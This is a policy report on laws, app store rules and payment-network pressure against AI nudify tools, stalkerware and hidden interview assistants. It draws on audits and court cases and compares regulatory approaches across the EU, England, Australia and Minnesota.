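Minnesota bans anyone from advertising or promoting a nudify service. This would be the best answer to the gateway pages that Shultz and colleagues found, which make no images but send visitors to sites that do. The EU ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not advertising it, and Shultz and colleagues recommend extending the ban to gateway sites. However, Minnesota's law does not change Section 230, so a platform carrying someone else's advertisement would still have a defence.

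The tool laws usually don't cover the person who uploads the photograph. The AI Act excludes "personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a "deployer", a user with legal duties (*Prohibited AI Practices*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A schoolboy who uses a nudification tool on a classmate's picture at home therefore doesn't break the EU ban, though he may break his country's criminal law. Minnesota's statute allows suits only against someone who violated its ban, meaning whoever owns, controls or promotes the service. FOX 9's *Walz signs AI nudification ban in Minnesota law* overstates this when it reports that people can sue anyone who uses their photos for nudification.

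The strictest ban on a tool makes possessing it an offence. The UK Parliament did this only for generators of child sexual abuse images, and the offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Extending it to all nudify tools would let police act against someone who keeps one on a laptop, but they would have to search the laptop to find it.

### The exceptions, and what they do to a photo editor

The EU regulation has the most detailed exceptions. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions, pictures of people who don't exist, or partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Clothes try-on apps and medical simulations are lawful if they expose nothing or the person explicitly consents, and doctors may use such tools on a patient who can't consent, for example in an emergency. A service intended to make nudes of real people is lawful only if it has a reliable way to collect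 and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

English law has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A researcher who builds a nudify tool to train a detector could probably rely on the crime-prevention defence, but would have to prove that this was the purpose.

Minnesota's ban has one exemption, for services that require the user's "technical skill". The statute defines this as substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the result. The legislature evidently had programs such as Photoshop in mind.

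Suppose a company sells a photo editor with brushes and layers, and adds a feature that redraws any selected area from a typed instruction. The company isn't liable when a user paints a nude body onto a photograph by hand, because that takes skill. But if another user selects a woman's shirt, types two words and gets a realistic nude, the skill exemption doesn't apply and the company has probably broken the law, even if its filter stopped the previous thousand attempts. A hundred successful attempts could cost the company up to $50 million.

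The statute also has no exception for consent. The company is in the same position when a man uses the editor on his own photograph, or when a surgeon uses it to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction. The statute takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, so read literally, the ban could cover a shopping app that shows a customer in swimming shorts. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring that case, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

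The other laws are more lenient toward the same editor. The English offence would not apply, because a reasonable person would not think the company supplied the editor for making fake nudes unless its advertising suggested so. Australia's regulator couldn't send a notice, because the editor isn't predominantly designed or used for nudes. Under the EU regulation, the editor is lawful if it has a good filter. Without one, the company is in breach even if its advertising never mentions nudity. According to Köver, the ban would then apply to the part of the system that generates the prohibited images.

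For a product with many honest uses, the EU approach seems the best of the four. The English and Australian tests could fail to cover a general tool whose maker was careless, while Minnesota's could punish a maker who took precautions. The drawback of the EU approach is that companies have to guess what "adequate" means. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

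### The free-speech objection

Opponents of tool bans argue that software is expression and that a ban stops lawful speech along with the abuse. Punishing someone who posts a fake nude of a neighbour affects only that picture, while banning the program also affects artists, satirists and couples who want it for their own use. A cautious company will also remove more than the law requires. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against stalkerware, made a version of this argument against the NO FAKES bill in 2025, saying that the bill's rules on tools would give rights holders a veto over new technology.

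The main American answer to the argument that code is protected speech comes from the anti-circumvention rule, which bans tools for breaking copy protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the rule was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. A nudify site has an even weaker free-speech claim, since its users get a finished picture and never see the code.

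A challenger can still argue that Minnesota's ban regulates speech by content, because it applies only to tools that produce nudity. American courts allow such laws only under their strictest standard. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the state's supreme court upheld an earlier law on sharing private sexual images under that standard, partly because the law was narrow and applied only where the person in the picture had not consented. The nudification ban doesn't mention consent, which is its biggest legal weakness. Adding "without the consent of the person depicted" would do little to weaken the ban, because the sites have no reliable way of checking consent.

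The EU drafters answered this objection in the regulation's preamble, arguing that the interference with expression is justified because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, makes an exception for consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general tools. The English text is vulnerable for a different reason. "Information in electronic form" that "facilitates" the creation of fake nudes could include a written tutorial, which is much closer to ordinary speech than a website with an upload button. How far such bans apply to people who publish code or models is a separate problem.

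### Sellers abroad

A ban has little effect on a seller who can ignore it. The English offence covers acts abroad by UK nationals and by companies formed in the UK. A foreigner who offers the tool to customers in England may commit the offence there, but the police would still have to arrest him. Minnesota's statute gives the state's courts jurisdiction whenever the plaintiff lives there, but the US Constitution also requires the defendant to have some connection with the state. A Minnesota judgment against ClothOff's operators would also be as hard to collect as a New Jersey one.

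The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide, so blocking them completely across the EU would still leave about five-sixths of their traffic. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), the one inaccessible site was governed by Estonian law and appeared to have been taken down. One site on one day is weak evidence that the ban works better against sellers inside the EU, though they do have the most to fear from a fine.

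Mantzarlis also tested ten sites. To avoid undressing a real person, he and his co-author uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight started undressing it without payment and six showed a nude result for free. Most relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. The sites could argue that the test shows no violation, because the ban protects only identifiable real people and the woman didn't exist. Mantzarlis therefore proposes a legal safe harbour for tests with photographs donated by volunteers, or full access for regulators to how the sites process images. A drafter could write the safe harbour into the law from the start.

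National regulators are mainly responsible for enforcement in Europe. Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, and Ireland set up its AI office only five months before the ban. The Commission's own AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems built into the largest platforms. The Commission therefore seems to be responsible for Grok on X, while regulators in the 27 member states are responsible for small nudify sites.

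Blocking notices work better against foreign sellers because a regulator can send them to a company inside the country, without needing the seller's cooperation. Australia's Parliament passed its notice power in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*), so it has no record yet. Encouragingly, the eSafety Commissioner announced in November 2025 that a UK-based company had withdrawn its nudify services from Australia after a formal warning under existing rules. The sites had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month.

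### The older ban on essay mills

England and Australia had already banned essay mills, which sell students coursework to hand in as their own. Like the AI products in this report, that coursework deceives people other than its buyer.

Australia's 2020 law bans providing or advertising an academic cheating service, with up to two years in prison for commercial sellers. It also allows the Federal Court to order internet providers to block a site. The higher education regulator, TEQSA, won its first blocking order in 2021, then agreed on a procedure with the internet providers that avoids a court case for each site. In August 2022 they blocked 40 sites that had together received about 450,000 visits a month, and the number of blocked sites later passed 200. In September 2025 TEQSA sued Chegg, a large American study-help company, alleging that its paid question-and-answer service had answered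 university assignments for students.

In 2022 England made it an offence to complete an assignment for a student commercially, or to advertise such a service. The only penalty is a fine, and the Act has no site-blocking power like Australia's. By 2025 there had been no reported prosecution, and essay mills were still advertising openly. The two countries banned much the same thing, so the difference in results probably comes from the Australian regulator's powers and its willingness to use them. A student can get around a block by using a VPN, which hides her location, or by finding a new site, but blocking still makes cheating less convenient and removes the appearance of a legitimate business.

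Both laws came before ChatGPT, and neither requires a human author. The Australian definition covers work that makes up a substantial part of an assessment task the student must do personally, which would include answers a hidden assistant supplies during a university exam. The English definition would fit a service that writes coursework with AI. But the same wording could describe a general chatbot, which writes thousands of essays a day for students without being sold for that purpose. English law gives a defence to a provider that did not know, and could not reasonably have found out, how a student would use its work. A general chatbot company could try that defence, but it would not be open to a company with the slogan "cheat on everything".

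Neither law applies to job interviews, because both protect only educational institutions. A legislature that wanted to cover interviews could borrow from both kinds of ban. It could define the banned product as software that supplies answers during an interview or exam and is designed to hide itself from the person conducting it. An exception for disability aids would protect, for example, a deaf employee whose captions don't appear on a shared screen. The ban could also include advertising, where the evidence against such products is strongest. A civil fine would be more proportionate than prison, because these products do less harm than nudify tools.

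## Getting the app removed from stores

App stores can act against sellers whom courts struggle to reach. The nudify apps that researchers found in Apple's and Google's stores in 2026 came from developers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Armenia, Indonesia and Vietnam, among other places, and the two companies could remove them without serving court papers. Both companies already had rules against such apps. During 2026 they took down dozens of these apps after receiving a list, and researchers found dozens more when they next checked.

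### What the store rules forbid

Google Play has the more specific rule on undressing. It bans apps that "degrade or objectify people", such as those that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer labels them a prank. Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* quotes this rule alongside a wider one against sexual content, which matters for apps that can undress people but are marketed as video editors.

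Apple relied on more general wording until October 2026. The April edition of its *App Review Guidelines* banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". It also let Apple remove an app without notice if people ended up using it primarily for pornography or for objectifying real people. Because that rule depends on how people mainly use an app, a general photo editor passes easily even if thousands of its users make fake nude images of classmates.

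On 16 October 2026 Apple changed its App Store guidelines. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares the company's announcement with the new text. The guideline on user content now names nonconsensual intimate imagery and covers "AI content creation apps". Developers who lack appropriate safeguards or don't fix a violation after notice may be in breach of Apple's code of conduct. The announcement describes a duty to "proactively prevent" such images, but the rule lists the same four general safeguards as before: a filter, a way to report content, a way to block abusive users, and contact details. The change still matters for general tools because, as under the EU regulation, a popular editor can now break the rule by having no adequate filter, however most of its customers use it.

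Apple also added guideline 2.5.19 against "bait-and-switch" apps, which show reviewers one purpose and switch to another after approval. According to Rechsteiner (2026), *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, the penalties are removal from the store and exclusion from Apple's developer programme. But the April guidelines already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and threatened expulsion, and Apple said in October that it had long prohibited nudify apps. In Tsai (2026), *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, a software developer finds it telling that Apple responded to a failure of enforcement by strengthening the rules.

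Google's policy on stalkerware is again more specific than Apple's. It allows monitoring apps only for parents and for organisations managing their staff's devices. These apps must show a permanent notification and a recognisable icon, and developers can't present them as spying tools. The policy bans tracking a spouse even with the spouse's knowledge and consent, so it is stricter than the FTC's order against Retina-X. Apple's guidelines require apps to get consent and give a visible or audible signal whenever they record what the user does.

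### How a removal happens

A developer opens an account, submits the app and answers questions that determine its age rating. A reviewer then tests the app against the store's rules. Apple asks developers to describe every new feature specifically in notes to the reviewer, so the check depends partly on their honesty. If the app passes, it goes on sale, and the store may not look at it closely again until somebody complains.

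Many of the complaints that worked in 2026 came from journalists and researchers. OECD's *Meta and Apple Fail to Block AI Deepfake App* (2026) describes Kromix, an app on Apple's store that made fake nudes of real women, including prominent American politicians. It was removed after media inquiries in August. Indicator's *meta is still running thousands of ads for ai nudifiers* reports that Google deleted three face-swap apps after a similar inquiry. One had more than 100,000 downloads and an "Everyone" rating. Apple didn't respond to Indicator about three related apps on its store. Women shown in fake nudes are less able to complain because they usually don't know which app made the images.

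Once Apple takes up a complaint, it can ask the developer to explain. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that, under a June rule change, Apple may then take the app down until the developer shows improvement. For egregious or repeated violations, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer.

Developers can also keep an app in the stores by fixing it. AI Dress Up, made by the Polish company Bizo Mobile, offers to show users in different outfits and has had more than 10 million downloads. When researchers tested it in January, it produced a nude, blurred it with the warning "+18 content detected", and invited them to tap to see it. The developer said the app shouldn't behave like that and within days released an Android version with stronger checks. For a general app with honest customers, a working fix is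 better than removal.

The last step is closing the developer's account, which takes down everything the developer sells. Apple closed 193,000 accounts in 2025, for all kinds of violations, according to Rijo. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, argues in posts quoted by Tsai that the company has become careless with this power. He writes that in his time a separate fraud team made these decisions and closed accounts only for real fraud, such as manipulated ratings. Since about mid-2026, he has seen reviewers close accounts themselves, with no apparent oversight. He describes a notice, sent to the developer of an AI photo app, that did not identify any app, version, date or screenshot.

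Shoemaker is describing the cases he has seen, and Apple may have had evidence that it didn't share. But if he is right, Apple risks punishing developers of honest products who can't find out what they did wrong. The punishment also does more harm to a developer with one account and a reputation to lose than to a seller who opens accounts under many names and loses little when Apple closes one.

### Three audits of nudify apps

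The best evidence on how well the stores enforce their rules comes from three audits published in 2026 by the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies. In each, researchers searched the stores, downloaded apps and tried to undress pictures of AI-generated women. For face-swap apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body. In the first two audits, they used only free features. When an app had none, they counted it if its menu offered templates for undressing a person in an uploaded photo.

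The January audit searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and also tested apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. It found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store, for a total of 64 different apps, since 38 were on both. Google told CNBC that it had suspended several, and hours later it had removed 31.

In April, the group tested how easily an ordinary search leads to such apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* describes searching for seven terms on new accounts and testing the first ten results for each. Of 46 different apps on Apple's store, 18 could undress a woman or put her in scanty clothing, as could 20 of 49 on Google Play. Autocomplete suggestions led to nine such apps on Apple's store and two on Google's, some of which may already have been counted. Both stores also sold ads for nudify apps in the search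 results.

The removal rates below are calculated from the group's counts. The April rates are ranges because of the possible overlap.

| Audit and store | Apps found | Apps removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Google Play | 55 | 31 | 56% |
| January, Apple | 47 | 27 (28 by Apple's count) | 57–60% |
| April, Google Play | 20–22 | 7 | 32–35% |
| April, Apple | 18–27 | 15 | 56–83% |

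These figures run only to each report's last update, and Google said in April that its enforcement was continuing. They also depend on what counts as a nudify app. The group included apps that would only put a woman in a bikini, because Google's rules mention people who are "minimally clothed". The maker of Kindroid, a chatbot that refused a topless picture but supplied one in a bikini, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content under any standard definition. A lawyer for the face-swap app Reface, which had bikini and Playboy templates, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully compliant. Some apps that stayed up therefore reflect a disagreement about the rule, and removal rates would probably be higher for apps that make full nudes.

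Pressure also changed some apps that stayed in the stores. DreamFace and RemakeFace, which made topless images in January, produced only bikini images when the researchers tested them again. The Grok app refused to undress the test pictures, but Uncensored AI, an app built on Grok's image generator, produced a topless woman on request. The developer of Uncensored AI said he hadn't known that Grok could do this. He then tightened the settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating.

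Tech Transparency Project's October audit, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), examined children's access using four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Each store had two accounts, one with parental controls and one without. The researchers ran 14 searches on each account and tested the first 15 results. They found 135 nudify apps, and every account could download dozens of them. The controls were supposed to limit the boy to apps rated for his age and require a parent's approval. But the ratings are based on what developers say about their own apps, so the parent would see the same harmless description as the store.

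Both stores had by then blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple had also blocked "AI NSFW". The remaining terms included ordinary ones such as "AI photo editor", "AI try on" and "AI kiss". Google said it had suspended violating apps and restricted related search terms, but did not give a number. Apple announced its rule changes three days after the group asked it for comment.

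The three audits can't show whether the problem grew. The October searches used twice as many terms as those in April and went deeper into the results, so they would have found more apps even if the available apps had not changed.

### What the download totals measure

The audits also report the apps' downloads and revenue. The apps on the January list had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. The April list had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue, and the October list had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The figures come from AppMagic, an analytics firm, and cover each app's entire history and all its uses.

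Growth in undressing can't explain the jump from 483 million to 5.5 billion downloads in six months. The October searches caught more big general-purpose editors, which people mostly download to retouch selfies or animate pictures. The average app in those results had about 41 million downloads. Bodiva, whose "Show Off Body" template completely undressed the person in a test picture with one tap, had little more than 10,000 in January. No published figure separates undressing from other uses, and only the developers, who can see what their servers produce, could supply one.

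Apple and Google have a financial incentive to keep general editors that also undress people. They take a commission on subscriptions, and going by the totals, they lose far more by removing one of these editors than by removing Bodiva. They can avoid most of that loss by requiring the developer to add a filter, as the October rule does.

### Apps that hide what they do

Face-swap apps are a large part of the problem because their descriptions don't need to mention nudity. One study tested 155 of them from Apple's and Google's stores and found 109 unsafe, about 70%. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that people had downloaded the unsafe ones almost 60 million times from Google Play alone. Some developers had merely failed to add safeguards. Many others kept their store listings tame but advertised on pornography sites and social media to people who wanted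 sexual fakes. A reviewer who reads only the listing will miss these advertisements, which are the best evidence of an app's purpose.

A search that returns no nudify apps therefore doesn't prove that a store has removed them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June its searches found none. Four months later the Tech Transparency Project found its 135 apps, most likely because they appeared under everyday search terms. Blocking explicit search terms helps, since a boy who types "undress" no longer gets a list of tools, but the apps can stay in the store.

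In July 2026 San Francisco, which had already sued nudify websites, wrote to demand the removal of 13 nudify apps. A letter like this can put more pressure on a firm than a press inquiry, because it can start the 30 days the firm has to act under California's AB 621.

In November 2026 researchers described a network built to defeat store review. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it comprised more than 400 apps and websites, and that the apps posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. Once installed, each app contacted a server, which decided whether to show the harmless version or a generator of sexual deepfakes. One trigger for the generator appears to have been arriving through an explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms, so a reviewer who opened the app directly would have seen the harmless version. The researchers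 traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology, which reportedly removed signs of its connection after they made contact.

Apple replied that it reviews every app and that these had complied when reviewed. The developers had then changed the website that supplied the apps' content. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps. Dividing 19 by 400 does not give a removal rate, because the 400 includes websites and Android apps, and Gangwar reports that both companies had taken down a substantial number.

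Apple's explanation is accurate. However the guidelines are worded, a check before listing can't detect behaviour that begins afterwards. Tsai argues that reviewers can only police this kind of deception after the fact. If so, stores would do better to check apps repeatedly, on ordinary phones and through the advertisements that customers click. The new bait-and-switch rule would make these checks more productive. Because the disguise is itself a violation, a reviewer who catches an app changing its behaviour doesn't have to decide whether it is mainly a nudify tool.

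### Stalkerware on Google Play

Stalkerware went through a similar cycle several years earlier. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee et al., 2018) found that most apps that could be used to spy on a partner were dual-use products, such as child-safety and anti-theft apps, and that some of their makers encouraged customers to use them on partners. In July 2019 the security company Avast reported seven apps on Google Play that it considered stalking tools. Google removed all seven, which together had about 130,000 installs.

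The largest removal followed a study by Roundy and colleagues, *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (2020). They had anonymised records of the apps on about 50 million Android devices that ran Norton's security software. Their algorithm started from known surveillance apps and ranked others by how often they appeared on the same devices. It ignored store descriptions, so an app couldn't avoid detection by describing itself as harmless. They reported 1,095 apps to Google, which removed 813, or 74%. That is a higher share than Google removed after either of the first two nudify audits. The reported apps also included tools for harassment, fraud and impersonation, so 813 isn't a count of stalkerware alone.

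After Google tightened its stalkerware policy in October 2020, apps that openly offered hidden monitoring moved mainly outside its app store. *No Privacy Among Spies* (Liu et al., 2023) analyzed 14 leading Android spyware apps, which customers generally installed from the sellers' own websites. Catwatchful spread the same way.

The removals made spying less convenient, because a customer now has to allow apps from "unknown sources" on the other person's phone. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers this step deters, but Kaspersky's figures show that many continue. Google's rule also still allows visible monitoring apps in the store. A husband who controls the family's phones can install one as a parental app, and his wife may see the icon every day without being free to delete it.

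### Hidden assistants

Neither company seems to have removed a hidden assistant for deceiving interviewers or examiners. Apple's ban on hidden features would not help much, because it requires an app's functions to be clear to "end users and App Review", and the interviewer is neither. The user of a hidden assistant knows what it does, and the developer can explain it to the reviewer.

Apple protects third parties in a few of its other rules. It rejects apps for anonymous or prank calls and text messages, and it doesn't accept "for entertainment purposes" as an excuse for an app that gives false information. A rule against software that hides from the other people on a call would fit with these. Google's policy on deceptive behaviour is already broader. It excludes apps that help their users mislead others, and its examples are mostly generators of fake identity documents and diplomas. Read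 literally, the policy would cover a phone app sold for cheating in interviews and another that fakes receipts.

Removing an app from stores would do little to a company like Cluely because its main product is a laptop program, and customers are used to downloading those from a company's website.

### What a removal leaves in place

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads there but doesn't delete the copies people already have. In the October audit, apps that Apple and Google had taken down kept working on the test phones, presumably because the developers' servers were still responding. A boy who installed a nudify app before its removal could keep using it. The consequence is worse with stalkerware, because the remaining copy is on the phone of the person it monitors.

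Developers can also return under another name. Store removal hurts companies with a known brand most, because they lose their reviews, ranking and subscribers. The operators of the disguised network had hundreds of apps and domains, so they could treat each one as expendable. Closing an account helps only if opening another is expensive or exposes the person behind it, which is one reason Google's identity checks for Android developers matter.

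Many customers don't need an app store to use nudify tools. Nudify websites work in a phone's browser, and Apple's guidelines recommend the open internet to developers whose apps don't suit its store. Nudify bots on Telegram run inside a messaging app with many legitimate uses, so to stop them, a store operator would have to remove Telegram or persuade its owner to act.

Installing apps from outside the store is normal on Android. On iPhones it is now possible in the European Union, through other marketplaces or developers' own websites, and in Japan, through other marketplaces. Apple still checks these apps, but against fewer rules. The April 2026 guidelines banned hidden features in them but not pornography. The October changes allow Apple to block these apps if they facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children.

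## Cutting off payment

Nudify websites and stalkerware companies that offer downloads from their own sites can operate without an app store, but nearly all of them have to collect money from strangers. The easiest way to do that is by card, and a seller can accept cards only if several other companies agree to serve it.

### How a card payment works

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how card payments are processed. When a customer pays $10 for credits on a nudify site, for example, the site sends the card number and price to the seller's bank, which forwards them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the buyer's bank. The buyer's bank checks the amount, the country, a code for the seller's type of business and the money available, then approves or declines the payment. If it approves, it sets the $10 aside. The answer returns to the site by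 the same route. The money moves later, typically within a day or so, when the seller's bank submits its approved payments in a batch.

Most small sellers open an account with a payment processor such as Stripe, Square or PayPal instead of dealing directly with the seller's bank. The processor collects money for many sellers through its own arrangements with banks. Apple Pay and Google Pay add another company, which passes the buyer's card details to the seller.

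A payment processor can reject a seller's application or close its account later. The seller's bank can order the processor to drop a seller. The card network can fine the seller's bank and, as a last resort, stop it from serving sellers at all. The buyer's bank can decline a payment, but it sees only the seller's account name and business code, so it can't easily recognise a nudify site.

Banks take these decisions seriously because the seller's bank has to cover a disputed charge if the seller has vanished. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales for card processing, while a business that banks consider high-risk might pay 10% or more. The bank also commonly holds back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and the seller can lose that money if the bank closes its account.

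The networks set the rules that banks and processors must follow. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) summarises the main ones. Before opening an account, a processor must find out who the seller is, where it is and what it sells, and check it against a list of sellers the networks have excluded. It must then monitor the seller. If it finds that the seller is deceiving buyers or breaking the law, it must close the account and report the reason to the networks.

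Other network rules also apply to nudify tools. Visa requires a sale to be legal both where the buyer is and where the seller is, so England's ban matters for sales to buyers there even if the seller is registered in Belize. Mastercard forbids sales that it judges could damage its brand. Since 2021 it has also required sites that sell pornography to document the age and consent of everyone shown, which a nudify site can't do for a woman who doesn't know the picture exists.

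But the card system's main warning sign, an unusually high share of disputed charges, doesn't work for these products. A man who paid for a fake nude and received one has nothing to dispute, and if the picture was bad he may be too embarrassed to complain to his bank. The seller can therefore have a lower dispute rate than an honest shop with slow deliveries.

### How pressure reaches the banks

Buyers rarely complain, so investigators have to. A website doesn't show which bank serves the seller, so investigators make a test purchase with a card from a bank that has agreed to help, and that bank's records identify the seller's bank and account. The investigators can then complain to the card network, which tells the seller's bank to act or face fines. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* reports that processors working for counterfeiters try to detect and block test purchases while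 letting real customers through.

An investigator could test a nudify site by buying credits without uploading a photograph. The operator would still receive the money, which is one reason the Institute for Strategic Dialogue didn't buy anything for its study.

The complaints that McCoy and others studied came mostly from trademark owners. A drug company could object to fake Viagra because it owned the name, and the payment networks had a procedure for such claims. A woman shown in a fake nude has no trademark, so she has to argue that selling the tool is illegal or breaks the rules on adult content. Until 2026, few places had banned the tool itself.

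Officials can also press payment companies to act. On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general, three of them from US territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about fake intimate images. They asked each company to describe how it finds and cuts off sellers of these images and of the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to search for these sellers without waiting for reports. The National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025) describes the group as bipartisan.

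The attorneys general cited two precedents: Mastercard's decision to stop serving Pornhub in 2020 and the loss of card processing at Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Within days of losing Visa and Mastercard, Pornhub took down millions of videos from uploaders whose identity it hadn't verified.

The letter set no penalty or deadline. Of the six companies, only Mastercard responded promptly to Payments Dive's request for comment, saying it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity on our network" and investigated cases it learned about. That promise covered less than it seemed to when so few laws banned the tools. It covers more since new bans took effect in 2026.

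The attorneys general had a legal reason to ask rather than threaten. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site with a large adult section, and both soon did. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered him to stop threatening the companies, because an official may not use such threats to suppress speech. The attorneys general opened their 2025 letter by acknowledging the companies' free-speech rights.

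Legal liability gives payment companies a stronger incentive to act than a letter does. On 4 September 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Nuvei, a payment processor that it accused of handling more than $30 million for a fake technical-support business called Reimage. The agency alleged that Nuvei's staff had rated the business "very bad" and that the company had helped it avoid the card networks' fraud checks. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million, almost a thousand times the fine that pcTattletale's founder received for selling stalkerware.

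In their statement on the case, Ferguson and Meador wrote that the FTC must show that a processor knew, should have known or deliberately avoided knowing about a seller's misconduct. They will also assume that a processor knows whatever the networks' required checks would have uncovered, so it can't protect itself by skipping checks it has a duty to make. This is much stricter than their view of Rytr, in which thousands of drafts from a single account did not show that the company knew of any fake review.

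Reimage cheated its own customers, so the case fits ordinary consumer law. But the commissioners' wording also covers sellers whose transactions involve unfair practices or "otherwise unlawful conduct". Since the FTC treats hidden monitoring as an unfair practice, it could plausibly use the same theory against a processor that knowingly served a stalkerware company, though it hasn't yet brought such a case. California's AB 621 gives payment companies a more direct reason to act against nudify operators once they receive evidence.

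### What nudify sites accept

The attorneys general wrote that sellers of these tools take payment through the big payment companies and display those companies' logos. The evidence is mixed on whether the companies process the payments. Among 181 nudify websites, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue detected Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. Visa's branding appeared on 19 and Mastercard's on 14.

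These counts show that a name, logo or piece of code was on the site. The researchers did not check whether a payment would go through, and they found no evidence that the companies knew. They found Stripe's code on only two more sites, and the other 25 just mentioned the company. The figure for Square might also include sites that used the word "square" for a picture format.

The researchers then followed the payment steps on 28 of the busier sites and found that card buttons often led to a cryptocurrency service. The customer sees what looks like a normal Visa checkout, but the operator receives cryptocurrency. Banks may see only a purchase of digital currency, or nothing at all, and can't tell what the money was for. The processor whose logo is on the page may have no account to close, although it could object to the misuse of its logo.

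A card payment is still part of that chain, so the pressure could move to the company that exchanges card money for cryptocurrency, which also has a bank and in many countries needs a licence. The institute suggests that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority look at this step as it writes rules for crypto firms.

At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that users buy through Apple's or Google's app store. Many nudify bots on Telegram take only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google process the purchase, but they don't see which bot later receives the Stars. Telegram does, so it is best placed to stop these payments. The attorneys general wrote to Apple Pay and Google Pay, which are separate from the app stores' billing systems.

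One site with more than a million visits a month also used go-betweens. It recruited people to accept customers' money through their personal payment accounts and pass it on, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. To the payment company, each transfer looks like one person paying another. The arrangement is probably expensive and unreliable, since the operator has to trust strangers with its income. A busy site's use of it suggests that the site had trouble getting ordinary card processing, though it may just want to offer every payment option.

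Some operators also split the business between companies. One of the busiest sites used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service, with registrations in England and Belize. A processor that checks only the first company could find an ordinary English firm. The networks' rules require checking what the customer receives for the money, which would reveal the service being sold.

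The study has no earlier count for comparison, so it can't show whether the 2025 letter changed anything. The heavy use of cryptocurrency could mean that processors turned these sellers away, or that operators chose it to stay anonymous. Explicit references to cryptocurrency appeared on 24 of the 181 sites. The institute considers this an undercount because some services create a new address for every payment.

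### Evidence from other illicit markets

Nobody has published a study of what happens to a nudify site or stalkerware seller before and after it loses the ability to accept card payments. The best evidence comes from two other trades, where researchers could watch sellers lose their payment accounts.

McCoy and colleagues studied 40 networks that sold medicines or counterfeit software, mostly through spam and manipulated search results. Over about two years they attempted 676 purchases, and 429 succeeded. With help from the banks that issued their cards, they traced the payments to 30 sellers' banks. They also got details of roughly 170 complaints that trademark owners had made against particular accounts. In almost every case, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

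The researchers then looked at what happened when they next tried to buy from the same seller, comparing accounts that had attracted a complaint with accounts that sellers had stopped using for other reasons.

| Next purchase attempt | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
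| No further successful purchase | 21% | 18% |

Complaints forced many sellers to change banks, but barely increased the share that stopped accepting the researchers' payments. A seller that changed banks could forfeit the money its old bank was holding, in many cases more than $1 million, but most stayed in business.

The average combines two trades with very different results. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Among pharmacies, the share was lower with complaints (4 of 32) than without (26 of 141). The numbers are small, but messages on Russian-language forums support the contrast. One participant wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed.

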